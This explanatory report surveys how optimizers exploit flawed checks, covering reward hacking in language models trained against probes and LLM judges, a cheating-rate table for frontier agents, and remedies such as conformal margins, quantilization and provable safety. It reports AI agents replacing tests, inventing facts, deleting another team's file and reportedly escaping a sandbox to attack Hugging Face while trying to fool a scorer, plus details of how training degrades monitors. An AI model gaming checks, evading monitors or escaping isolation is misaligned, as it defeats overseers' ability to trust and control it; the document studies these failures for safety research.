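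None of these studies directly measured whether training moved a policy toward its filter's errors. The touchdown study came closest. It applied the same frozen filter to policies trained with and without it and found no sign of the effect, but those policies also played very differently. With the crude filter at α = 3, the policy beat the best safe return and was never safe, as we would expect from exploitation. But any policy that pursued this reward would have headed for the edge, and no policy trained without the filter was tested under it, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from training.

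The studies also differed in how they penalized violations. A violation lost the match in the touchdown game and ended the run in the car tasks of Oh and colleagues, so training discouraged unsafe actions even when the filter accepted them. The vehicle on the line lost no reward for leaving the safe region, and its two most lenient filters produced policies that were almost never safe. A hospital robot would have the same problem if its simulator and filter both left out the stairs.

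## What happens when language models are trained against their monitors?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list of numbers, and the score depends on three tests. A function that sorts would pass, but so would one that stores the three expected outputs and returns them. Storing the outputs is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. The tests work like the hospital robot's distance rule, and a program that passes them without being able to sort corresponds to a false acceptance.

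A monitor is a model or probe that scores an AI system's outputs or internal activity for unwanted behavior. A monitor used only to measure hacking, and not to train the system, is a held-out check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes cheating easy for coding agents, uses a language model as a judge in this way. The judge detected unambiguous hacks very well, and hidden tests added little to detection. If a developer also reduces the model's reward whenever the judge flags an answer, the judge becomes a built-in check, and training can teach the model to exploit the judge's errors.

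### How often current models cheat

The AI safety startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists current cheating rates for 20 models, in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan repeated each test five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

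| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough enough that the order of the best models is uncertain (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Readers can't tell from a low rate whether the developer repaired its training tasks, trained against monitors, or did both. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which helps the benchmark remain a held-out check.

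The UK's AI Security Institute reports the same problem in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its researchers found cheating in all their capability evaluations. Cheating can also do damage outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

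### When the reward itself is a learned model

No program can test whether an answer is helpful or polite. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard solution. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and a reward model learns to give each answer y a score r(y) that predicts their choices:

chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = 1/(1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

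When the reward model scores one answer 1 point above another, the lead corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. A 2-point lead corresponds to 88%. Training then makes the language model favor answers with high scores. The reward model is a learned approximation used inside an optimization, like the networks that stood in for unknown constraints. Liu and colleagues warn that training may exploit its weaknesses.

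The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training maximizes

average reward − τ × KL(π‖π₀),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities π differ from the original probabilities π₀, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Like a validity domain, the penalty keeps the optimizer near familiar territory. At the optimum, an answer that scores Δ points more than another has its original odds multiplied by exp(Δ/τ). Suppose the original model gives a hack one time in a thousand and an honest answer otherwise, and the reward model wrongly scores the hack 3 points higher. With τ = 1, the hack's share rises to about 2%. With τ = 0.3, it rises to 96%.

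In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human raters and trained others to imitate it. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the scores it gave kept rising, while the stand-in's scores rose at first and then fell, an effect called reward-model overoptimization. A developer who watched only the imitation's scores would have missed the decline.

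### Three tasks with loopholes

Adding a monitor gives training a second score to optimize. Wong, Engels and Nanda studied the results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks, and it learned to cheat on each without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged cheating.

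| Task | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the tests |
| Medical advice | 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, otherwise 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's suggestion | Agreeing with a patient who is wrong |
| Biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of them that are true, and writing quality | Inventing facts |

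The researchers ran each experiment with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. The training method generates 16 answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The researchers used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. For the coding task, they trained it on unrelated examples of deception. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read each answer along with a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. In the simplest design, an answer lost 3 points if the monitor's score passed a threshold.

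Without a monitor, all ten coding runs ended in hacking. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or correct answers fell below half their original rate. With the simple probe or judge penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. The models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained with the loophole closed. Those trained against the probe did slightly worse than before training.

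### Random errors and patterned errors

The studies of safety filters couldn't separate the effect of a filter's errors from other differences between policies. Wong and colleagues came closer by building simulated monitors that used the true labels, with some flipped at random to give an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. The 90% and 70% simulated monitors matched or beat real monitors of the same or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

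Suppose hacks come in two styles, A and B, and all of them pass the tests. A hack scores 3.5 points if it goes unflagged and 0.5 if it is flagged. One monitor misses 10% of hacks at random, whatever their style, so both styles average 0.8 points and training favors neither. A second monitor flags every B and no A. If 10% of hacks are style A at the start, this monitor also catches 90% of them. But A scores 3.5 points and B scores 0.5, so training makes A more common. If each round of training doubles the odds of A against B, then after five rounds A makes up 78% of hacks and the monitor catches only 22%.

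The planner with two built-in checks got less protection from unrelated errors, because a single unsafe plan that passed both checks was enough to cause a failure. Training, by contrast, changes a model's tendencies. If a monitor with random errors misses one hack, it still has a 90% chance of catching the next similar one. A developer who let the model write thousands of answers and used any that the monitor accepted would lose this advantage.

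Developers also can't make a real monitor safe by adding random errors to its verdicts, since style A would still escape detection more often than style B. Wong and colleagues could create purely random errors only because they had the correct labels.

Even a monitor with random errors has to catch enough hacks to make honesty pay. If it is 90% accurate, a hack earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when hacking starts to spread, so it earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 before the monitor acts, and 1.25 after false alarms. More generally, let c be the share of hacks the monitor catches, f its false alarm rate, s the success rate of honest attempts, and w the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing the tests. Honesty pays better when

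w(c − f) > 1 − s.

Wong and colleagues do this kind of calculation only for the 90% monitor. Extending it to the 70% monitor and to the real probe, with the accuracy they measured on test data, gives more complicated results.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | False alarms | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
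| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Real probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The real probe missed half the hacks in this test, so hacking would have earned more reward than not hacking even if the model had never adapted to the probe. The probe's failure is therefore only partly evidence of learned evasion. The same is true of the comparison with the 70% monitor, because hacking also earned more reward under that monitor.

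There is separate evidence that training made the monitors worse. In every run with a probe penalty, hacking first spread through errors the probe already made. Later, the probe also became less accurate on the trained model than it had been on the original. The penalty reached the model only as a lower reward, so training could reduce the probe's accuracy without direct access to the probe.

### Judges that took no part in training

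A careful developer might keep a different judge for the final evaluation. Wong and colleagues tested this on three runs in which Qwen3 235B had been the training judge and its accuracy had fallen by 43%. They gave the trained models' answers to three judges that were made by other developers and had not supplied any reward.

| Judge | Role | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
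| Qwen3 235B | Used in training | 43% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | Held out | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The held-out judges lost roughly three-quarters as much accuracy as the training judge. Training had selected answers that the training judge tended to get wrong, and the held-out judges tended to get them wrong too, so holding those judges out of training had not made their errors independent. This is a common-cause failure, as the earlier studies of shared mistakes among language models would suggest.

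The size of the effect is uncertain. The result comes from three seeds, and the confidence intervals are wide. All the judges used the same prompt, and the researchers suggest that a better prompt or stronger judges might have shared fewer weaknesses. Part of the fall in accuracy may come from a change in the mix of honest answers and hacks, even if the hacks themselves did not change. A judge that passes 95% of honest answers and catches half of all hacks is 77% accurate when 40% of the answers are hacks, but only about 55% accurate when 90% are. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing what share of hacks each judge catches from models trained with and without the monitor.

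A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of how well it would work during training. All four judges did about equally well on the validation data, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy and allowed less hacking during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B as the judge. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

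A probe trained on examples of the actual hack did much better than the one trained on general deception. The researchers trained it on hacks from three unmonitored runs, and it was 94% accurate on test data. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty, none ended in hacking. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but on those runs it scored the trained model's answers an average of 0.32 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same answers in the original model. Its scores did not drop in this way on the repeated seeds. A developer who looked only at the hacking rate on the new seeds would have missed the damage to the monitor.

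### Penalize or discard?

Wong and colleagues also tried penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for passing the tests, as well as different thresholds for flagging an answer. Weak or rare penalties didn't stop the hacking. The inequality explains part of this. With w = 0.5 and an honest success rate of 35%, c − f would have to exceed 1.3. It can't be greater than 1, so hacking would earn more reward than honest answers even with a perfect monitor.

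Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking. With w = 2, c − f needs to exceed only 0.325, so the original probe's 0.41 would be enough. But in runs with a probe, stronger penalties were also modestly correlated with greater declines in the probe's readings. That correlation was 0.24 in magnitude, compared with 0.65 between the monitor's influence on the reward and the reduction in hacking. Under the harshest design, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of the runs degenerated, and the model gave almost no correct answers.

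Developers can instead discard flagged answers so that the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty, training compares flagged and unflagged answers to the same question and shifts the model toward whatever distinguishes the unflagged ones. Discarding the flagged answers removes that comparison, which is a likely reason it completely prevented the decline in the probe's readings.

Discarding did not stop the hacking, however, because hacks that the probe had missed from the start still earned full reward. Discarding therefore protected the probe from further damage but did not correct its existing errors. With judges instead of a probe, discarding worked no better than a penalty.

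Training on easier problems reduced hacking without any change to the monitor. The model's initial success rate was 20% on the standard training set and 49% on an easier one. With the easier set, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking started an average of 70 steps later. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference, so they did more than briefly delay hacking. A model that can earn reward honestly has less to gain from a hack, so a monitor can be less accurate and still remove that gain.

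### Redesigned monitors

The researchers applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the threshold so the monitors flagged more answers, and they replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and discarded answers the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. The table gives the change in the hacking rate compared with training without a monitor.

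| Task | Monitor | Simple penalty | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

Both redesigned medical monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

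The medical probe was a poor classifier. On test data, the simple version caught 18% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of other answers, with 62% accuracy. The redesigned version caught 75% and wrongly flagged 48%, with 61% accuracy. The redesign probably worked because false alarms do little harm when the developer only discards the flagged answers. Discarding an honest answer wastes a training example, whereas penalizing it trains the model to avoid honest answers.

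The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training, which helps explain its weak result. With the redesigned judge, the share of true facts in the biographies was 32%, compared with 11% without a monitor. Yet the unmonitored model scored higher overall, 1.46 against 1.25, even when the researchers counted detail only once. As with the learned constraints in the mazes, an engineer comparing only the scores would have picked the wrong system.

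These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. They set the probes' thresholds using labeled examples from the medical and biography tasks, which a developer facing an unknown hack could not do. The researchers recommend using monitors in addition to careful task design, because removing a loophole also removes the reward for using it.

### The same monitor score with very different behavior

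After training, a developer may use the monitor's score to judge whether the penalty worked. Zhou and Tao (October 2026) tested whether a low score is good evidence of this in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on short programming problems. The reward came from one visible test per problem, and the main hack was to write a program that passed only that test. They used two more tests per problem, which did not affect the reward, to identify programs that failed on other inputs.

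Two of their monitors estimated how early the model settled on its final answer. Each cut off the model's written reasoning partway through, had a frozen copy of the model answer from that point, and measured how often its answer matched the final one. An early match was suspicious because the hack needs no reasoning. The first, SCL, used five cutoff points, while the second, Cut, used one, a quarter of the way through. The third monitor was a probe.

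All three monitors passed a screening test before training. Given one hack and one honest answer, they scored the hack as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time. A fourth monitor, a judge, did so 51% of the time, hardly better than chance, and was left out.

They trained three models with each monitor, changing only the random seed. The table shows the share of answers after 120 training steps that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

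| Monitor | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Median SCL or Cut score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 0 in every run |
| Cut | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% | 0 in every run |
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% | 1 in every run |
| None (one run) | 98.4% | | | 1 |

All six models penalized by the SCL or Cut monitor during training had a median score of zero on that monitor, but their hacking rates ranged from 16% to 94% for SCL and from 9% to 93% for Cut. The average scores were not a reliable guide to hacking either. Among the Cut runs, the one with the most hacking had the lowest average, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

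The way Zhou and Tao calculated the penalty made a zero score easy to reach. An answer lost reward only if it scored above the average for the eight answers to the same question, so training pushed scores down without a target level. If all eight were equally suspicious, none was penalized. They also used a weak KL penalty, and earlier work had often found hacking under that condition. A low score might be more informative under other conditions.

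Three seeds per monitor are too few to estimate how often either monitor works or which is better. Even if hacking had occurred in all three runs with one monitor and none with the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.1). The three runs with less hacking might also have changed with more training, since one SCL run reached the researchers' threshold for persistent hacking only at step 96. Still, both outcomes occurred at the same score, however common each one is.

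The probe runs failed for a different reason. In the screening test, the researchers had read the probe at the end of the model's code, but the training software read it after an added exchange about whether the model had answered truthfully. The probe's score at that position was almost zero from the first recorded step, so the model received practically no penalty. The runs therefore don't show whether training can defeat a working probe. A developer could catch this mistake before training by checking that the probe still separates hacks from honest answers at the position where the training software will read it.

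Only the hidden tests distinguished the models that mostly hacked from the others. These tests run the program on new inputs, so they are unlikely to make the same errors as a monitor that measures when the model settles on an answer. However, a program with enough stored answers could still pass all three tests without solving the general problem.

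## What helps when the check must stay inside the optimizer?

Some checks have to guide the search. The hospital robot's planner would rarely produce a usable route without information about where people were standing, and a language model can't learn to write good answers without some measure of quality. In such cases, engineers can leave the check inside the optimizer and try to limit the harm its errors cause. A margin, the robust counterpart, a validity domain and a redesigned monitor each limit the harm from some errors. Engineers can also set the margin from measured errors, limit how hard the optimizer searches, train against the worst plausible objective, or prove that every accepted plan obeys the rule.

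### Margins from measured errors

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* sets the margin for a learned constraint with conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on data held out of its training. The main test is designing a chemical reactor that turns methane into hydrogen and benzene. The optimizer chooses five quantities, including temperature and tube length, to minimize cost while keeping the product flow at or above 50.

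The researchers simulated 1,000 designs, added measurement noise and used them as follows:

1. They trained a model ĥ on 800 designs to predict the flow y from the design x.
2. They trained another model, û, to predict how large ĥ's error would be for each design.
3. For each of the other 200 designs, they divided the actual error by the predicted error, which gives the score s = |ĥ(x) − y|/û(x).
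4. They sorted the 200 scores. For 90% reliability, the 181st smallest becomes the multiplier q̂.

The prediction interval for a new design is ĥ(x) ± q̂û(x). If the new design comes from the same source as the 200, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. It is therefore among the lowest 181 about 90% of the time, in which case the interval contains the measured flow.

An ordinary learned constraint requires only that the predicted flow ĥ(x) be at least 50. The conformal constraint requires the whole interval to be acceptable, so ĥ(x) − q̂û(x) must be at least 50. The margin q̂û(x) grows with the model's predicted error û(x). If q̂ is 1.5, a design with a predicted error of 0.4 needs a predicted flow of at least 50.6, and one with a predicted error of 2 needs at least 53.

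The researchers compared this with a single model and with ensembles, which are groups of models trained on random samples of the data. With an ensemble, the optimizer may use a plan only if about 90% of the models predict that it meets the constraint. The researchers solved 100 reactor problems with different costs and checked each solution against the simulator's equations. They also solved 100 versions of the food-basket problem, where the goal is to find the cheapest palatable basket. They aimed for at least 90% of the solutions to satisfy the true constraint.

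| Constraint | Reactor | Food baskets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Missed the target with all four kinds of model | Missed the target |
| Ensemble | Came close only with neural networks | Missed the target |
| Conformal | Met the target with all four kinds of model | Met the target |

The conformal method also met a 95% target. With neural networks, its reactor designs cost about 7% more than the ensembles' designs, and for the baskets the difference was about 1%. It found solutions much faster than the ensembles because the solver had to represent at most two models instead of up to 50.

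All 100 problems in each task used the same calibration data, so the results could change with a new sample, and the tests don't measure by how much. Nobody has a formula for palatability, so the researchers treated another neural network's predictions as the true values. They trained that network on all 5,000 recorded baskets, including the 2,500 they used to build the constraints, so the constraint and the supposed true values may share errors.

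### Calibration and selection

The interval's 90% coverage applies to a new design drawn the same way as the calibration designs. An optimizer chooses designs differently, and Thind and colleagues found much lower coverage at the points their optimizer chose.

The conformal study deals with this by assuming that, among truly safe designs and separately among truly unsafe ones, acceptance by the constraint doesn't change the chance that the interval contains the truth. The researchers say this assumption may fail if the accepted designs come from regions with little calibration data. To support it, they report that in a fresh sample of 1,000 designs, the intervals contained the true value for 95% of safe designs and 89% of unsafe ones. But this was a general sample, so the result doesn't test the assumption for designs selected by an optimizer.

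The assumption also has a logical problem. If the constraint accepts an unsafe design, the whole interval is at 50 or above while the true flow is below 50, so the interval does not contain the true flow. But the assumption requires the interval to contain the true flow for at least 90% of accepted unsafe designs, which is possible only if the constraint never accepts one. Taken literally, the assumption rules out the failures that the theorem is meant to limit, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

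Calibrating separately on unsafe designs does give a weaker guarantee, that the constraint will accept at most 10% of unsafe designs drawn at random. Many of the accepted designs can still be unsafe when safe designs are rare. In the reactor problem, at most about a fifth of the sampled designs reached a flow of 50. If 80% of designs are unsafe and the constraint accepts a tenth of those along with every safe one, 29% of the accepted designs are unsafe before the optimizer chooses any. A longer search can make this worse. These are worst cases, and the method did far better in the reactor test.

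Engineers can measure the effect of selection directly by running the finished optimizer on sample problems like those it will face and measuring the true outcome of each plan it returns. If 100 plans include no violations, the failure rate is probably below 3%. This test needs a trustworthy simulator or a safe way to try the plans. It loses its value if the engineers keep adjusting the margin until the optimizer passes.

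None of this helps with a hazard that is missing from the data. For example, if the measured outcome is product flow, calibration will not reveal that a design leaks.

### Limiting the search

Engineers can also limit how hard the optimizer searches. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes quantilization, a proposal of this kind by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of plans, such as the plans people use. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

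Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Its probability of choosing a plan is therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a causes, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

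Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The bound doesn't require knowing which plans are harmful, so it holds even for hazards the engineers forgot.

Suppose the hospital has records of the routes its porters take. The route times are roughly normally distributed, with an average of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. One route in 10,000 takes 45 seconds by going down the open stairwell, which is harmless for a porter but would wreck the robot. The fastest route that is safe for the robot takes 65 seconds.

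| Planner | Average time of the chosen route | Chance of choosing the stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the porters (q = 1) | 100 seconds | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 82 seconds | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 73 seconds | 1% |
| Full optimizer | 45 seconds | 100% |

With q = 0.1, deliveries take about a quarter longer than the fastest safe route, but the risk is at most ten times the porters' rate, however wrong the score is. The KL penalty used to train language models sets no such limit. In the earlier example, a weak penalty let a hack rise from 0.1% of answers to 96%. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have produced the hack at most 1% of the time.

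Generating N answers and choosing the highest-scoring one has a similar bound, because the chance of choosing any particular answer is at most N times its original probability. The bound gets weaker as N grows. If one answer in 10,000 is a hack and hacks score highest, the best of 10 is a hack about 0.1% of the time, but the best of 10,000 is a hack 63% of the time. According to *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), choosing the best of many language model answers leads to reward hacking, while more cautious methods often prevent the exploration needed to find very good answers.

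The trusted distribution has to be safe for the system that will use it. If 5% of the porters' routes used the stairwell, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could choose it half the time. Risk also accumulates with repetition. If each delivery has a 0.1% risk of a fall, the chance of at least one fall in 1,000 deliveries is 63%. The risk is larger still if the robot quantilizes each move separately instead of choosing a whole route. If a fall requires three unusual moves in a row, quantilizing can make each move ten times as likely and the whole sequence 1,000 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

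*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases where the score also leaves out benefits. Suppose the fastest tenth of the porters' routes each cause unrecorded damage worth 9, while each of the other routes does unrecorded good worth 1. The average hidden effect is zero, so the porters appear harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes damage worth 9 every time. Carey proves that quantilization has the best guarantee when the hidden benefits are limited. If only the hidden harm is limited, either full optimization or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee.

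Carey also tested the method on three games with faulty scores. In Mountain Car, the agent should drive to a finish line but earns its score by being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward but earns its score by leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent can exploit the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it keeps scoring points. In all three games, an agent trained to maximize the score exploited the fault and performed poorly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better.

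The quantilizers were less successful against plain imitation. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than an agent that imitated all the recorded games. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse. Video Pinball was the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee, but it also had the fewest recordings, at 380, so the top 1% was about four games. The guarantee covers exact quantilizers, and an agent trained on so few recordings only approximates one.

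### Training against the worst plausible reward

Quantilization makes no assumption about how the score relates to the true objective, but engineers who know roughly how well the two agree can use that information. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, such as one trained to imitate people, and a proxy reward that stands in for the true one. They assume the two rewards have correlation r in the situations the reference policy encounters. They then train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. This is the robust counterpart again, with uncertainty about the reward instead of the data.

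Suppose both rewards are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. Every reward in the set then has the form

rR + √(1 − r²)Z,

where R is the proxy and Z is an unknown part that has no correlation with it. The worst Z penalizes whatever the new policy does more often than the reference policy, apart from the part of that change that R already accounts for. The new policy's return under the worst reward is

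rG − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G²).

Here G is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its behavior differs from that of the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6. A policy with G = 2 and χ² = 5 has a worst-case return of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. For a more extreme policy with G = 3 and χ² = 25, the worst-case return is 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4. Ordinary training would select the extreme policy because its proxy reward is higher, while max-min training would select the moderate one.

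The researchers tested the method on five tasks:

- In the traffic task, self-driving cars merge onto a highway, and the proxy rewards speed instead of a short commute.
- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
- In the glucose task, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures the patient's expected costs instead of the health risk.
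- In the tomato task, the policy waters plants, and the proxy adds a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
- In the language task, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one is the truth.

The table compares max-min training with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A return of zero matches the reference policy.

| Task | True return, ORPO | True return, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
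|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training had a better worst case than ORPO on every task, but the worst case is what it optimizes. It did worse than ORPO on the true reward in three tasks. The pandemic task provides the best evidence that max-min training prevents reward hacking, because ORPO fell below the reference policy there and max-min training stayed above it.

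A more serious weakness is that all five max-min policies had negative worst cases. The reference policy scores zero under every reward in the set, so its worst case is zero, and training had therefore not found the best solution to the max-min problem. An engineer who cared only about the worst case would have kept the reference policy. The worst-case figures also leave out runs that entered situations the reference policy never encountered. The correlation gives no information about those situations, so the possible loss there has no limit.

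Part of the improvement came from measuring more accurately how far the policy's behavior had moved from the reference policy's. A neural network estimates this distance, and the original version of ORPO hardly trained that network. When Liu and colleagues trained it properly, ORPO's worst case on the traffic task improved from −19,600 to −13,500. On the tomato task, its worst case was −1.1, slightly better than with max-min training.

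Another version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars, with no negative weights. This rules out many strange rewards, and the worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But those figures assume that the true reward uses only the features in the proxy. In both tasks it also includes a feature that the proxy lacks, commuting time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic. When the researchers allowed for these missing features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so a positive result was no longer guaranteed.

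The method also depends on choosing a suitable r. In the tomato task, the reference policy's true reward before scaling was 5.96. Training with r between 0.2 and 0.6 improved on that, with a best result of 8.24 at r = 0.4. At r = 0.1 the reward fell to 0.13, and from 0.7 upward it was never above 1.02. Engineers can estimate r if they can obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behavior. Otherwise they have to guess, and a poor guess can produce a policy far worse than the reference policy.

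### Proving that a plan is safe

An optimizer can exploit a check only if the check makes mistakes. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach that aims to use proof to remove one source of mistakes. Its world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, its safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and its verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. If the world model includes chance events, the proof may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

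Suppose the hospital robot's specification is that it must never hit a wall. In its world model, as before, it brakes at 0.5 meters per second squared, so it needs v² meters to stop from speed v. If the controller never lets v² exceed the distance to the wall, the robot can always stop in time. A planner can then examine a million routes without finding one that follows this rule and still hits a wall in the model. If the proof is correct, a longer search doesn't make failure more likely, as it can with a learned check.

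The proof applies only to the robot in the model. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the real robot by only 0.25 meters per second squared. The fastest permitted speed at 4 meters from the wall is 2 meters per second, so an optimizer that minimizes delivery time will drive the robot at that speed. The real robot then needs 8 meters to stop and hits the wall at 1.4 meters per second. The proof also doesn't cover the stairwell, because the specification is only about walls.

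Engineers can widen the model to allow any braking strength from 0.25 to 0.5 meters per second squared. The proof then covers the wet floor, but the permitted speed at 4 meters drops to 1.4 meters per second. As with an uncertainty set, the proof can't show that the chosen range is wide enough.

A verifier is also software, and a long search could find a bug that makes it accept something it should reject. Engineers can reduce this risk by having a small, separate program check the finished proof. They can also prove less, as in the Simplex architecture, where only the backup controller and the switching rule need a proof.

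Researchers have since built parts of this design for narrow tasks, such as the plan verifier in *SafeInferCom* and the final check in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. The specification is much harder to write for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody has a formula for what makes an answer harmful.

Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses several models so that no one has to write that formula. It draws an answer from one model and is more likely to release it if the others were also likely to give it. If the models agree too little, it gives no answer. The method has a provable limit on risk when enough of the models are safe, typically a majority. But it can't detect a harmful answer that most of the models would give, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

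### Adding one check outside the search

Each remedy depends on an assumption that may be false without the optimizer's own results showing it, but a held-out check can reveal the error. Suppose the robot has a downward-facing sensor that detects 99% of drops and stops the motors, and the planner never receives its readings. If the sensor's misses are unrelated to the choice of route, it lowers the quantilizer's risk of falling from 0.1% to 0.001% per delivery. With the same sensor, the full optimizer still has a 1% risk because it always chooses the stairwell. The remedy inside the search and the check outside it work better together than either does alone.

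Engineers can also use the sensor to test the trusted distribution. If the porters' records imply at most one stop in 1,000 deliveries and the sensor stops the robot once in 20, the records don't describe the routes the robot is taking. Similarly, engineers who calibrate a constraint for 90% reliability can measure the true outcomes of a few of the plans the optimizer chooses. If 40% of them fail, selection has probably made the calibration unreliable.

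The table compares the remedies on the four kinds of specification error.

| Remedy | Misplaced threshold | Omitted hazard | Learned check wrong away from its data | Wrong model of motion | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin or robust counterpart | Yes, within the chosen range | No | Only with a known error limit | Yes, within the chosen range | A wide enough range |
| Validity domain | No | Sometimes | Mostly | Partly | Good data near the best plans |
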